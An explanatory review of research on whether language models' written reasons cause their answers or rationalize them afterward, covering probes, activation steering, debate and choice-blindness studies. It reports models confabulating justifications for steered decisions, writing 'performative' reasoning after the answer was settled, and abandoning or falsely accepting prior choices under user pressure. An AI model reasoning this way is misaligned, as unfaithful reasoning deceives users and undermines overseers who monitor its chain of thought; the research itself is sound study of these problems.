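*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in models that drive cars and control robots. Models that chose an action and then explained it did better than models that reasoned first. To see how much the reasoning affected the action, the researchers replaced a reason-first model's reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera image the same. The model's navigation score (F1, which penalizes both missed and mistaken decisions) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the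 model depended on its written reasoning, but deliberately wrong reasoning is much worse than what the model would normally write. The comparison of the two orders is also less controlled than in the image task, because Lin and colleagues trained the models differently for each order.

In both tasks, the answer depends mainly on the image, and text adds a step between the image and the decision. Text may add a similar step to any judgment that a model can make more accurately than it can explain.

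### How the content of the reasons changes

When a question has no agreed answer, accuracy can't settle whether the verdict or the reasons should come first, but the order still changes what models choose and how they argue. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. Another model then sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, appealing to rules or duties such as treating people equally.

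When models decided first, a larger share of their reasons was consequentialist, but they saved the larger group less often. The share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones was 0.052 when the models reasoned first and 0.230 when they decided first, so consequentialist reasons rose from about 53% of the total to about 62%. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first.

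This mismatch looks like rationalization, and another result points the same way. Across models, how often a model saved the larger group was more closely related to the kinds of reasons it gave before deciding than to the kinds it gave afterward. Samway and colleagues suggest that models may give reasons after the decision because an explanation is expected. However, the decisions also changed with the order, and different decisions call for different arguments. A stricter comparison would look only at dilemmas where a model made the same choice in both orders. Consequentialist language isn't a reliable sign of post-hoc reasoning either, because the study also found more of it in reasoning models' chains of thought, which come before the decision.

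Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, found a similar shift in a survey about affordable housing. They had three open models answer as simulated residents in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choices given with explanations matched the choice given alone.

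| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Explaining first changed 20.6% of Qwen's choices, 29.7% of Phi's and 35.3% of Gemma's. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, because the models' answers were somewhat random (see the middle column). Phi changed 20.6% of its choices even when the explanation came afterward, so explaining first added only about 9 percentage points, compared with about 34 for Gemma.

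The explanations also changed. When the models explained first, all three mentioned the distance to the proposed housing more often, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Qwen also mentioned affordability less often and the neighborhood more often. Qwen's and Gemma's answers became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi's changes mostly canceled out. Explanations from one format therefore can't be used to explain choices from another.

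Reasons that follow a verdict don't always support it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. One reply opened by recommending walking, then noted that the car has to be there to get washed, and ended by recommending driving. Jo calls this a post-hoc rationalization, but the reasoning contradicted the opening verdict instead of supporting it.

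That reply may be unusual. Jo also ran 20 trials with a long prompt that included an instruction to lead with specifics, and in one version every reply said to walk and none mentioned that the car had to be there. With a short prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, all 100 replies said to drive. Jo attributes the difference to the order of the answer and the reasoning, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, and Jo tested only one question.

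### Graders that score before they explain

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and many have it explain before it scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this order by swapping two fields in the grader's output, a true-or-false verdict and a written critique. The grader read a medical or scientific answer and judged one criterion at a time, such as whether the answer mentioned the stomach problems that iron supplements can cause. The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards for training small models and had a stronger model score the results.

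Having the grader give its verdict first produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was greatest with the weaker grader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one case, the trained model scored 0.302 on science questions when the grader wrote its critique first, 0.340 when it wrote no critique, and 0.346 when it wrote the critique last. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the last two scores should differ only because of the instructions and chance. Most of the improvement came from not writing a critique before the verdict.

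The results for the grader's own accuracy were more mixed. Verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, measured against the majority judgment of three stronger models. The grader was also more lenient with verdict-first than with critique-first, correctly identifying more of the criteria that an answer met but fewer of those it failed.

In seven of eight settings, critiques were more likely to support the verdict when they came after it. A critique written to fit a verdict will agree with it whether or not the verdict is right, so this increase does not by itself show better grading.

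*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger grader, OLMo2-32B, whose scores agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Each judgment also took about 10 tokens instead of 150, because the researchers needed only the score and could stop generation there.

### Field order in structured output

Programs often require a model's answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. The model writes the fields in order, so a template that puts the answer field ahead of the reasoning field makes the model answer before it reasons, even if nobody intended that. Studies of JSON usually change more than the order of the fields, though.

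*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared several ways of getting structured answers to hard competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in ordinary text, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it then answered without reasoning first. It solved 34% with a detailed JSON template that asked for step-by-step working, so some of the loss came from something other than answering early. It recovered most of the lost accuracy when it reasoned freely and then put the result into JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in ordinary text and with the detailed template.

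*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that changing only the field names shifted accuracy on mathematics problems. Some software also enforces the required format by blocking any token that would break it, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. A fair test of field order therefore has to keep the field names and the enforcement the same.

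A template can also stop a model from answering too early. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that some models solving logic puzzles in free-form text filled in a table of answers before working through the clues. JSON with a separate reasoning field made them reason first, and accuracy rose by 4 to 13 points for GPT-5.4-nano and Grok-4.1-fast.

### When hidden reasoning comes first

Many current models reason in a separate block before the visible answer. If $H$ is that hidden reasoning, the model draws its verdict from $P(A \mid Q, H)$, whether the verdict comes before or after the visible reasons. An answer-first format should then reduce accuracy only slightly, because the model has already had a chance to work through the problem.

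*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) offers some evidence that models reach their verdicts during hidden reasoning. It studied puzzles with several valid solutions and found that small reasoning models moved toward their final solution over much of the reasoning, instead of settling on it at the start. When such a model states its verdict on the first visible line, the verdict can still be the result of a long calculation.

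There is less direct evidence on the order of the visible answer. Qwen3-8B's small difference on fact-checking would fit the idea that hidden reasoning makes the order matter little, but Llama 3.1 8B showed a small difference without hidden reasoning. Among the graders, the order made little difference with gpt-oss-20b, which can reason in a separate channel but is also a stronger model than the other grader. Either fact could explain the result. A better test would give Yu and colleagues' arithmetic problems to one reasoning model in both orders, with its thinking on and then off.

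However, turning thinking off doesn't always make a model answer first. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with thinking disabled and found that they often still wrote out their reasoning before the answer. They did this least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. Researchers therefore need to check the outputs to know whether a model answered first.

The order can affect the justification even when it doesn't affect the verdict. The model writes its visible reasons after the verdict, from $P(R \mid Q, H, A)$, and they need not match the hidden reasoning. A reader can compare the two if the hidden reasoning is available, but a prefilled answer leaves no hidden reasoning to compare.

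## Whether the answer was settled before the reasoning began

Even when no conclusion is forced, a model that writes its reasoning before its answer may have settled on that answer before it started. In that case, it uses the reasoning to justify an answer it had already chosen, much as it would justify a forced conclusion.

Two papers from 2023 raised the possibility that a model's answer is settled before its reasoning begins. Both changed the text that models read. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that cues in a prompt could sway a model's answer, while its reasoning gave a plausible case for that answer without mentioning the cue. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied with the task and model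 size, and larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on the written reasoning. Later researchers have also examined activations, the numbers a model computes at each token.

### Reading the answer in advance

Cox and colleagues looked for such answers, which they call pre-committed. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. The models had to say whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether a social action was acceptable, or whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, just before the reasoning began.

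They then built a probe, a simple tool for predicting something from activations. Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the list of activations for question $i$ at one layer of the model, and let $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$ be the training questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{yes}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{yes}}} \mathbf{x}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{no}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{no}}} \mathbf{x}_i$$

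This gives a direction from a typical "no" to a typical "yes". A new question $j$ gets the score $\cos(\mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{w})$, which is higher the more closely its activations line up with that direction. Cox and colleagues report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it will answer "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

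| Task | Probe AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

Cox and colleagues suggest that the probe did worst on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while they reason. The average results fit this explanation, but the results for individual models don't. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its answers were the easiest to predict (0.88). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.69). Reasoning also helped about as much on sports as on logical deduction, even though the probe could usually predict the sports answers.

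The probe may be detecting something simpler than a decision. One test sentence has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and a model could represent the mismatch while processing the question. When the researchers translated the probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible" instead of labels such as "yes" or "no". They argue that such a concept can still reasonably be called a pre-committed answer if, in context, it is enough to determine the model's response.

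### Pushing the model toward the other answer

A probe can predict an answer from activations that play no part in producing it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. At every token $t$ after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha \mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. On questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers pushed it toward the wrong answer. As a control, they also pushed it equally hard in a random direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$. They needed this control because any large push can disrupt a model, and a model that is just guessing on yes-or-no questions will change about half its answers. Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than the control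 for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, whose answers mostly stayed the same under the random pushes.

GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning behind the changed answers on two points, whether its premises were true and whether its conclusion followed from them.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
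| **At least one premise false** | Confabulation | Hallucination |

One example of confabulation is the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B received a puzzle in which limes were the cheapest fruit and had to judge whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest and then answered no.

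Hallucination was more common than confabulation, the category that looks most like rationalization. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, GPT-5-mini labeled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It gave the same label on a second run 81.5% of the time. Hallucination became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of the hallucinated responses probably came from models that could no longer reason properly.

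With both steering and a forced conclusion prefix, someone else chooses the verdict and the model supplies the reasons. A prefix puts the verdict in the text before the reasons, where the model can read it, without altering how the model computes. Steering changes the computation and adds nothing to the text, and the model writes its reasons before reaching the imposed verdict.

This makes the steering results harder to interpret. Steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that word directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. That could explain the limes example but not the Messi example, where the false premise came earlier. There, steering may have distorted the model's view of the facts, from which it then reasoned normally. In that case the reasons would have led to the answer, and the response would not be a rationalization. Cox and colleagues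 cite the non-entailment cases, in which the answer changed without support from the reasons, as evidence against this reading. Those cases show that steering can bypass the written reasoning, but not that it did so when the model confabulated.

### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was still above 0.9. Steering changed barely more answers than the control did, even on anachronisms. The researchers suspect that such models depend more on the reasoning they write, but say their steering method may not work well on this kind of model.

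Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In their tests, the model chose whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A probe could predict this choice before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Its predictions got worse early in the reasoning but recovered by the end. The first prediction matched the last more than 80% of the time.

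Steering also changed these models' decisions. At the strongest setting, it changed between 11% and 79% of them, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction changed none. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward calling a tool, it noted the same limitation, then reasoned that the right action must be to set the volume to 100.

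Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. In one set of tests, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53, they judged that the model had mainly invented support, such as facts or wishes the user never expressed, and in the other five, that it had acknowledged a real obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning often rationalizes a decision made earlier. But Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. On the same benchmark, the strongest push toward a tool call changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. If the decision had already been settled and the reasoning only justified it, reasoning should have made little difference. The push may have shifted the reasoning a little at each step, with each shift affecting what the model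 wrote next. Reasoning also gives the push more tokens to act on, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other about GPT-OSS-20B. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the model's tool choices before it reasoned, but they did not try to steer the model. It may also be much easier to tell from the prompt whether a model should call a tool than whether a conclusion follows from several premises.

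### How the answer changes along the way

Researchers can also track an answer without reading activations. They stop the model partway through its reasoning, make it answer immediately, and repeat this at many points. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence, mainly with Qwen3 models. If $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_i$ is the answer after sentence $i$, the last change comes at

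$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and that after the last change it wrote another 760 tokens on average without altering the answer. The 32% figure combines very different tasks. When the researchers counted only answers that held for several sentences, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 77% of questions with a numeric answer, 37% of search queries, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1% of tool choices. Removing all of the reasoning lowered its accuracy by 60 percentage points on the numeric questions and 15 on the multiple-choice ones. The paper's title therefore describes tool choices much better than mathematics.

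A model can give a stable answer without having good grounds for it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the model's answer stayed the same throughout for about half of the questions, but only 5.2% of its final answers were correct. Some of the stable answers must have been guesses that the model never improved on.

Question difficulty seems to matter in much larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared forced answers and a probe with a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and identified which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the forced answers and the probe were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level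 science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1 they improved almost together, so the answer became clear in the written reasoning at about the same time as the probe could detect it. The difference between the two question sets was smaller in GPT-OSS-120B.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in an answer but writes as if it were still deciding. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had given one option a probability above 90% from the first step. But on a question about Python 3, the model first favored the Python 2 answer, then brought up the difference between the versions, and the answer in its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

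Boppana and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. This happened in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and in 4.5% otherwise, which suggests that signs of doubt often reflect real uncertainty. But these signs did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe, so they are not a reliable guide to when an answer changes.

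In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in the final answer often jumps within a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, it came 43–68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the benchmark, compared with 13–23% in Gemma 4 26B. After the jump, the models often continued to hedge and recheck without changing their answers.

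Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics to test whether the text before the jump mattered more than the text after it. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed intact in 27% and 72% of runs. The later reasoning mattered less, but errors in it could still mislead the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of the earlier text, because a model with errors after the jump could still read the correct work before it. The researchers had also dropped every case in which the model was right without reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how often an answer is settled from the start.

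Forced answers show what a model would say if it had to stop reasoning, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. *Many Solutions, One Answer* measured where continued reasoning led on its puzzles with four or six valid solutions. The researchers cut each response's reasoning at every tenth of its length and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the typical puzzle, the share of continuations that reached the original solution first hit 90% when the cut was 40–80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. That share rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial guess, such as supposing that one item goes in a certain place. This was an exploratory test with 24 puzzles per model, but it suggests that what the models wrote helped determine which solution they chose.

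### What early prediction can and can't show

Some probes applied during reasoning may detect the next word instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. They picked moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another, trained to find the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to read only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens earlier to 85.7% one token earlier.

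This doesn't happen everywhere. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. They had also changed the task and the type of probe, so they can't say which change made the difference. The problem is less serious for Cox and colleagues' probe, because at the colon the model is about to start its reasoning, not its answer.

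A probe can also succeed by using information that is available in the text. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, compared its probe with a predictor that saw only the text. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, within chance variation of the text predictor's 0.63. It reached 0.976 only at the end. The same comparison would be useful for tool choices, because some of those prompts offer no tools, which makes the decision obvious from the text.

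Even when a model does decide early, its later reasoning can still affect the answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by interfering with the reasoning in 50 correct answers per model and task. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it, and put the edited text in the model's turn. The table gives the share of answers that changed, as a range across the five models.

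| Task | Reasoning removed | Reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social actions | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning tests whether the model needs it to reach the same answer, while making it wrong tests whether the model will follow reasons that support a different answer. If the model draws on both the question and the reasoning, its answer can stay the same in the first test and change in the second. Suppose, as a simplification with invented numbers, that the question contributes +2 toward yes, sound reasoning contributes +1, and the model says yes whenever the total is positive. Removing the reasoning lowers the total from +3 to +2, so the answer stays yes. Replacing it with reasoning that contributes −3 lowers the total to −1, so the answer becomes no. The removal test misses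 the reasoning's contribution because the question alone is enough to keep the total positive.

Cox and colleagues similarly conclude that an answer can form before the reasoning and still be open to change. On sports, their probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.96, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of them. Early activations can therefore predict an answer well even if the model won't reliably give that answer without its reasoning.

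The second test also needs careful interpretation, because it counts keeping the correct answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning even when the model noticed the planted error.

The edited reasoning is itself a kind of prefill. The probe predicted the model's answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, on both anachronisms and social actions, but wrong reasoning changed most of the answers about anachronisms and far fewer of those about social actions. How early a model's answer can be predicted is therefore a poor guide to how likely the model is to keep that answer when someone else writes part of its turn.

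## Defending an assigned position or a choice the model did not make

A user can openly assign a model a stance or falsely tell it that it has already chosen one. Both approaches may lead to similar arguments, but only the false claim presents the conclusion as the model's own.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) summarizes decades of experiments in which people wrote an essay against their own view and then moved toward the view they had argued. They moved further, or moved at all, only when they believed they had chosen to write the essay. If ownership works similarly in models, a model should defend a conclusion more firmly when it treats the conclusion as its own. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the conclusion the same and change only who it is attributed to.

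### Arguing one side of a debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that a model assigned the wrong answer isn't lying if it would have given that answer anyway. They therefore measured each model's own view before assigning it a side.

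Carro and colleagues began with 300 opinion questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each one five times. They counted a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent, which left 145. This procedure measures how stable an answer is, and they concede that it is a fairly weak test of belief. It is good enough for studying assigned stances because it shows how each model answers when it isn't assigned a side.

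In simultaneous debates, where the models write each round without seeing each other's latest argument, every model argued both sides of every question. In sequential debates, one model picked its side and the other had to argue the opposite side. Before picking, the model read a description of a judge whose views were likely to conflict with its own. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. A model's choice of side can therefore be a tactic, so it does not show that the model holds that view.

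Each debater wrote three arguments of about 200 words, under instructions that forbade it to concede. Claude 3.5 Haiku then picked the winner, with instructions to be objective instead of playing the judge described earlier. To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the predicted chance that debater 1 wins is

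$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Each of the four models received two debate ratings, one for arguing in line with its prior belief and one for arguing against it. Debaters with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the stronger one a 64% chance. All four models had a higher rating when they argued for the side they believed. In a separate test, a single model tried to persuade a judge who asked it questions, and the pattern was the same whether the model chose its side or was assigned it.

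GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each of four models had written for opposite answers to the same question. For all four, it more often found the argument that contradicted the model's own belief clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to models.

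A simpler explanation for both results is that some sides are easier to defend. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. The four models and the judge presumably all believe the answer is no, so "no" would win most of the debates, and each win would count as a success for arguing in line with belief. In simultaneous debates, the judge favored the same side in 84.5% of its decisions on a typical question, regardless of which models were arguing. A model defending "yes" has to work harder, which could make its arguments look better when GPT-5-chat reads them on their own.

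Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not separate the effect of a model's belief from the effect of the side's strength. A cleaner test would use questions on which the models disagree and compare arguments for the same side from a model that believes it and one that does not.

A well-made argument is no sign that the model would have reached its conclusion unprompted. Arguments for an assigned stance are literally post-hoc rationalizations, because someone else chose the conclusion first, but they need not mislead anyone who has seen the instructions.

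### Whether advocacy changes later answers

A model can argue for a side without changing its own answer. To test whether its answer has changed, researchers can end the task and ask for the model's own view. They compare $P(A \mid Q)$, the probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$, with $P(A \mid Q, E)$, the probability of the same answer when the context also includes $E$, the text the model wrote. The model's weights stay the same, so any change lasts only while $E$ remains in the conversation. If the probability does change, the model may still be playing its role, or it may be responding to $E$ as it would to anyone's text on the subject. The change is an ownership effect only if the model leans toward $E$ because it wrote $E$.

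Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 favorable and 50 critical essays about Vladimir Putin, along with 50 essays about the normal distribution as a control. They then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and give its true perceptions. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. Its ratings were higher after favorable essays and lower after critical ones. The instructions make it less likely that GPT-4o was still playing a role, but they don't separate the effect of writing the essay from the effect of having it in the conversation.

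A second study, with 900 runs, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In one version, the researchers demanded a particular essay. In the other, they told GPT-4o it could choose freely, but that they already had more essays of one kind, so the other kind would be more useful. Psychologists use the same technique with people. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

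| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Critical | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the favorable and critical conditions was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the gap appeared even without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come just from having a one-sided text in the conversation. They attribute the increase to something like the human drive for consistency, and call it a functional analog of selfhood. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays and found that differences in quality did not explain the increase. But the choice and no-choice requests also differed in other wording, and GPT-4o could have been responding to that instead.

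Lehr and colleagues also report that the shifts were much larger than those usually found in people. That comparison is weak, because their measure divides the shift by the spread of the answers. Repeated answers from one model probably vary much less than answers from many different people, so the same shift in points would look larger for the model.

Cummins and colleagues dispute the role of authorship in their commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay's tone affected GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written the essay. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the criticism in *Reply to Cummins et al* and present new data that they say invalidate it. If the commentary is right, GPT-4o does not need to regard the essay as its own for its ratings to change. The case that it does regard the essay as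 its own then depends on the extra effect of choice, which the essay's tone alone would not explain.

Longer conversations can change answers too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety-related requests, had pairs of models debate them, and then asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated answers, compared with 44.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

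Each model also read its opponent's arguments, which could have moved it away from the side it was defending, so these figures don't isolate the effect of defending a position. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers, more than it did after debating. Models also changed between 6.7% and 27.2% of their answers to political survey questions after reading long political texts that they had neither written nor defended. In a smaller test with conservative texts, masking the sentences most relevant to the questions made little difference to how often Grok 4 changed its answers, so a text's general slant may matter more than the facts in it.

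Geng and colleagues also tested whether debates changed the models' actions, for example by giving the models tasks in which each available tool implied a position. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions in 40.0% of cases, more often than it changed its stated answers. GPT-5 did so in 40.6% of cases, less often than it changed its stated answers. So asking a model for its opinion doesn't fully test whether a debate has changed what it will do.

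Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tracked the models' stated views during the debate itself. They assigned one model to support a controversial statement and another to oppose it, and let them talk for 20 turns. After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire about its stance, scored from 1 to 5, with the whole conversation and its role instructions still in context. A model that was only playing its role should therefore have kept reporting its assigned view.

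Assigning a stance determines what a model argues much more reliably than the views it reports afterward. When Ko and Geiping had models support or oppose a statement, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral answers in both roles, and in some cases a GPT model assigned to oppose the statement became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned that way when it was given no side, so its consistency is weak evidence about the role's effect. If arguing for a side were enough to make a model believe in it, the reported views should have held firm or become more extreme, though the partner's arguments may have outweighed any such effect.

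### Defending a choice that someone switched

In choice-blindness experiments, a person chooses between two items and the experimenter secretly swaps them before asking for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts the original experiments by Johansson and colleagues, in which people choosing between photographs of faces noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Wu ran a similar experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot answers. On some trials, the page that asked for a justification displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants could not see their original choice, and they caught only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant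 praised its specific and accurate information.

Wu then tested 15 models, but left their original choices in view. Each model compared two chatbot answers, named the better one and gave its reasons. The user then calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. In a control condition, the user said the same thing but named the answer the model had chosen. In a pressure condition, the user also correctly named the model's choice but openly pressed the model to abandon it.

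Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, however, the median model gave up its real choice in 91.4% of cases. That figure covers 13 models because Wu excluded two for a flaw in the procedure.

When a model did accept a false claim, it could reverse its earlier judgment. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first criticized one answer as unhelpful and repetitive. After the user said that the model had preferred that answer, it called the same answer focused, clear and relevant. This was the only such case in 100 trials, and the model's initial preference had been weak. In the main experiment, models also accepted false claims more often when their preferences were weak.

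The results for people and models are not directly comparable, because the models could check what they had written. A closer match to the human experiment would fabricate the model's earlier reply so that it agreed with the false claim, though it is unclear whether the model would notice. Wu tested a milder change by having models first give their choice without reasons. Acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six still rejected nearly every false claim.

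Wu concludes that some models rely on shallow text matching instead of genuine self-monitoring. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its only record of an earlier choice is the conversation. Still, the result shows that some models needed more than a record of their choice to reject the false claim, and that their written reasons helped.

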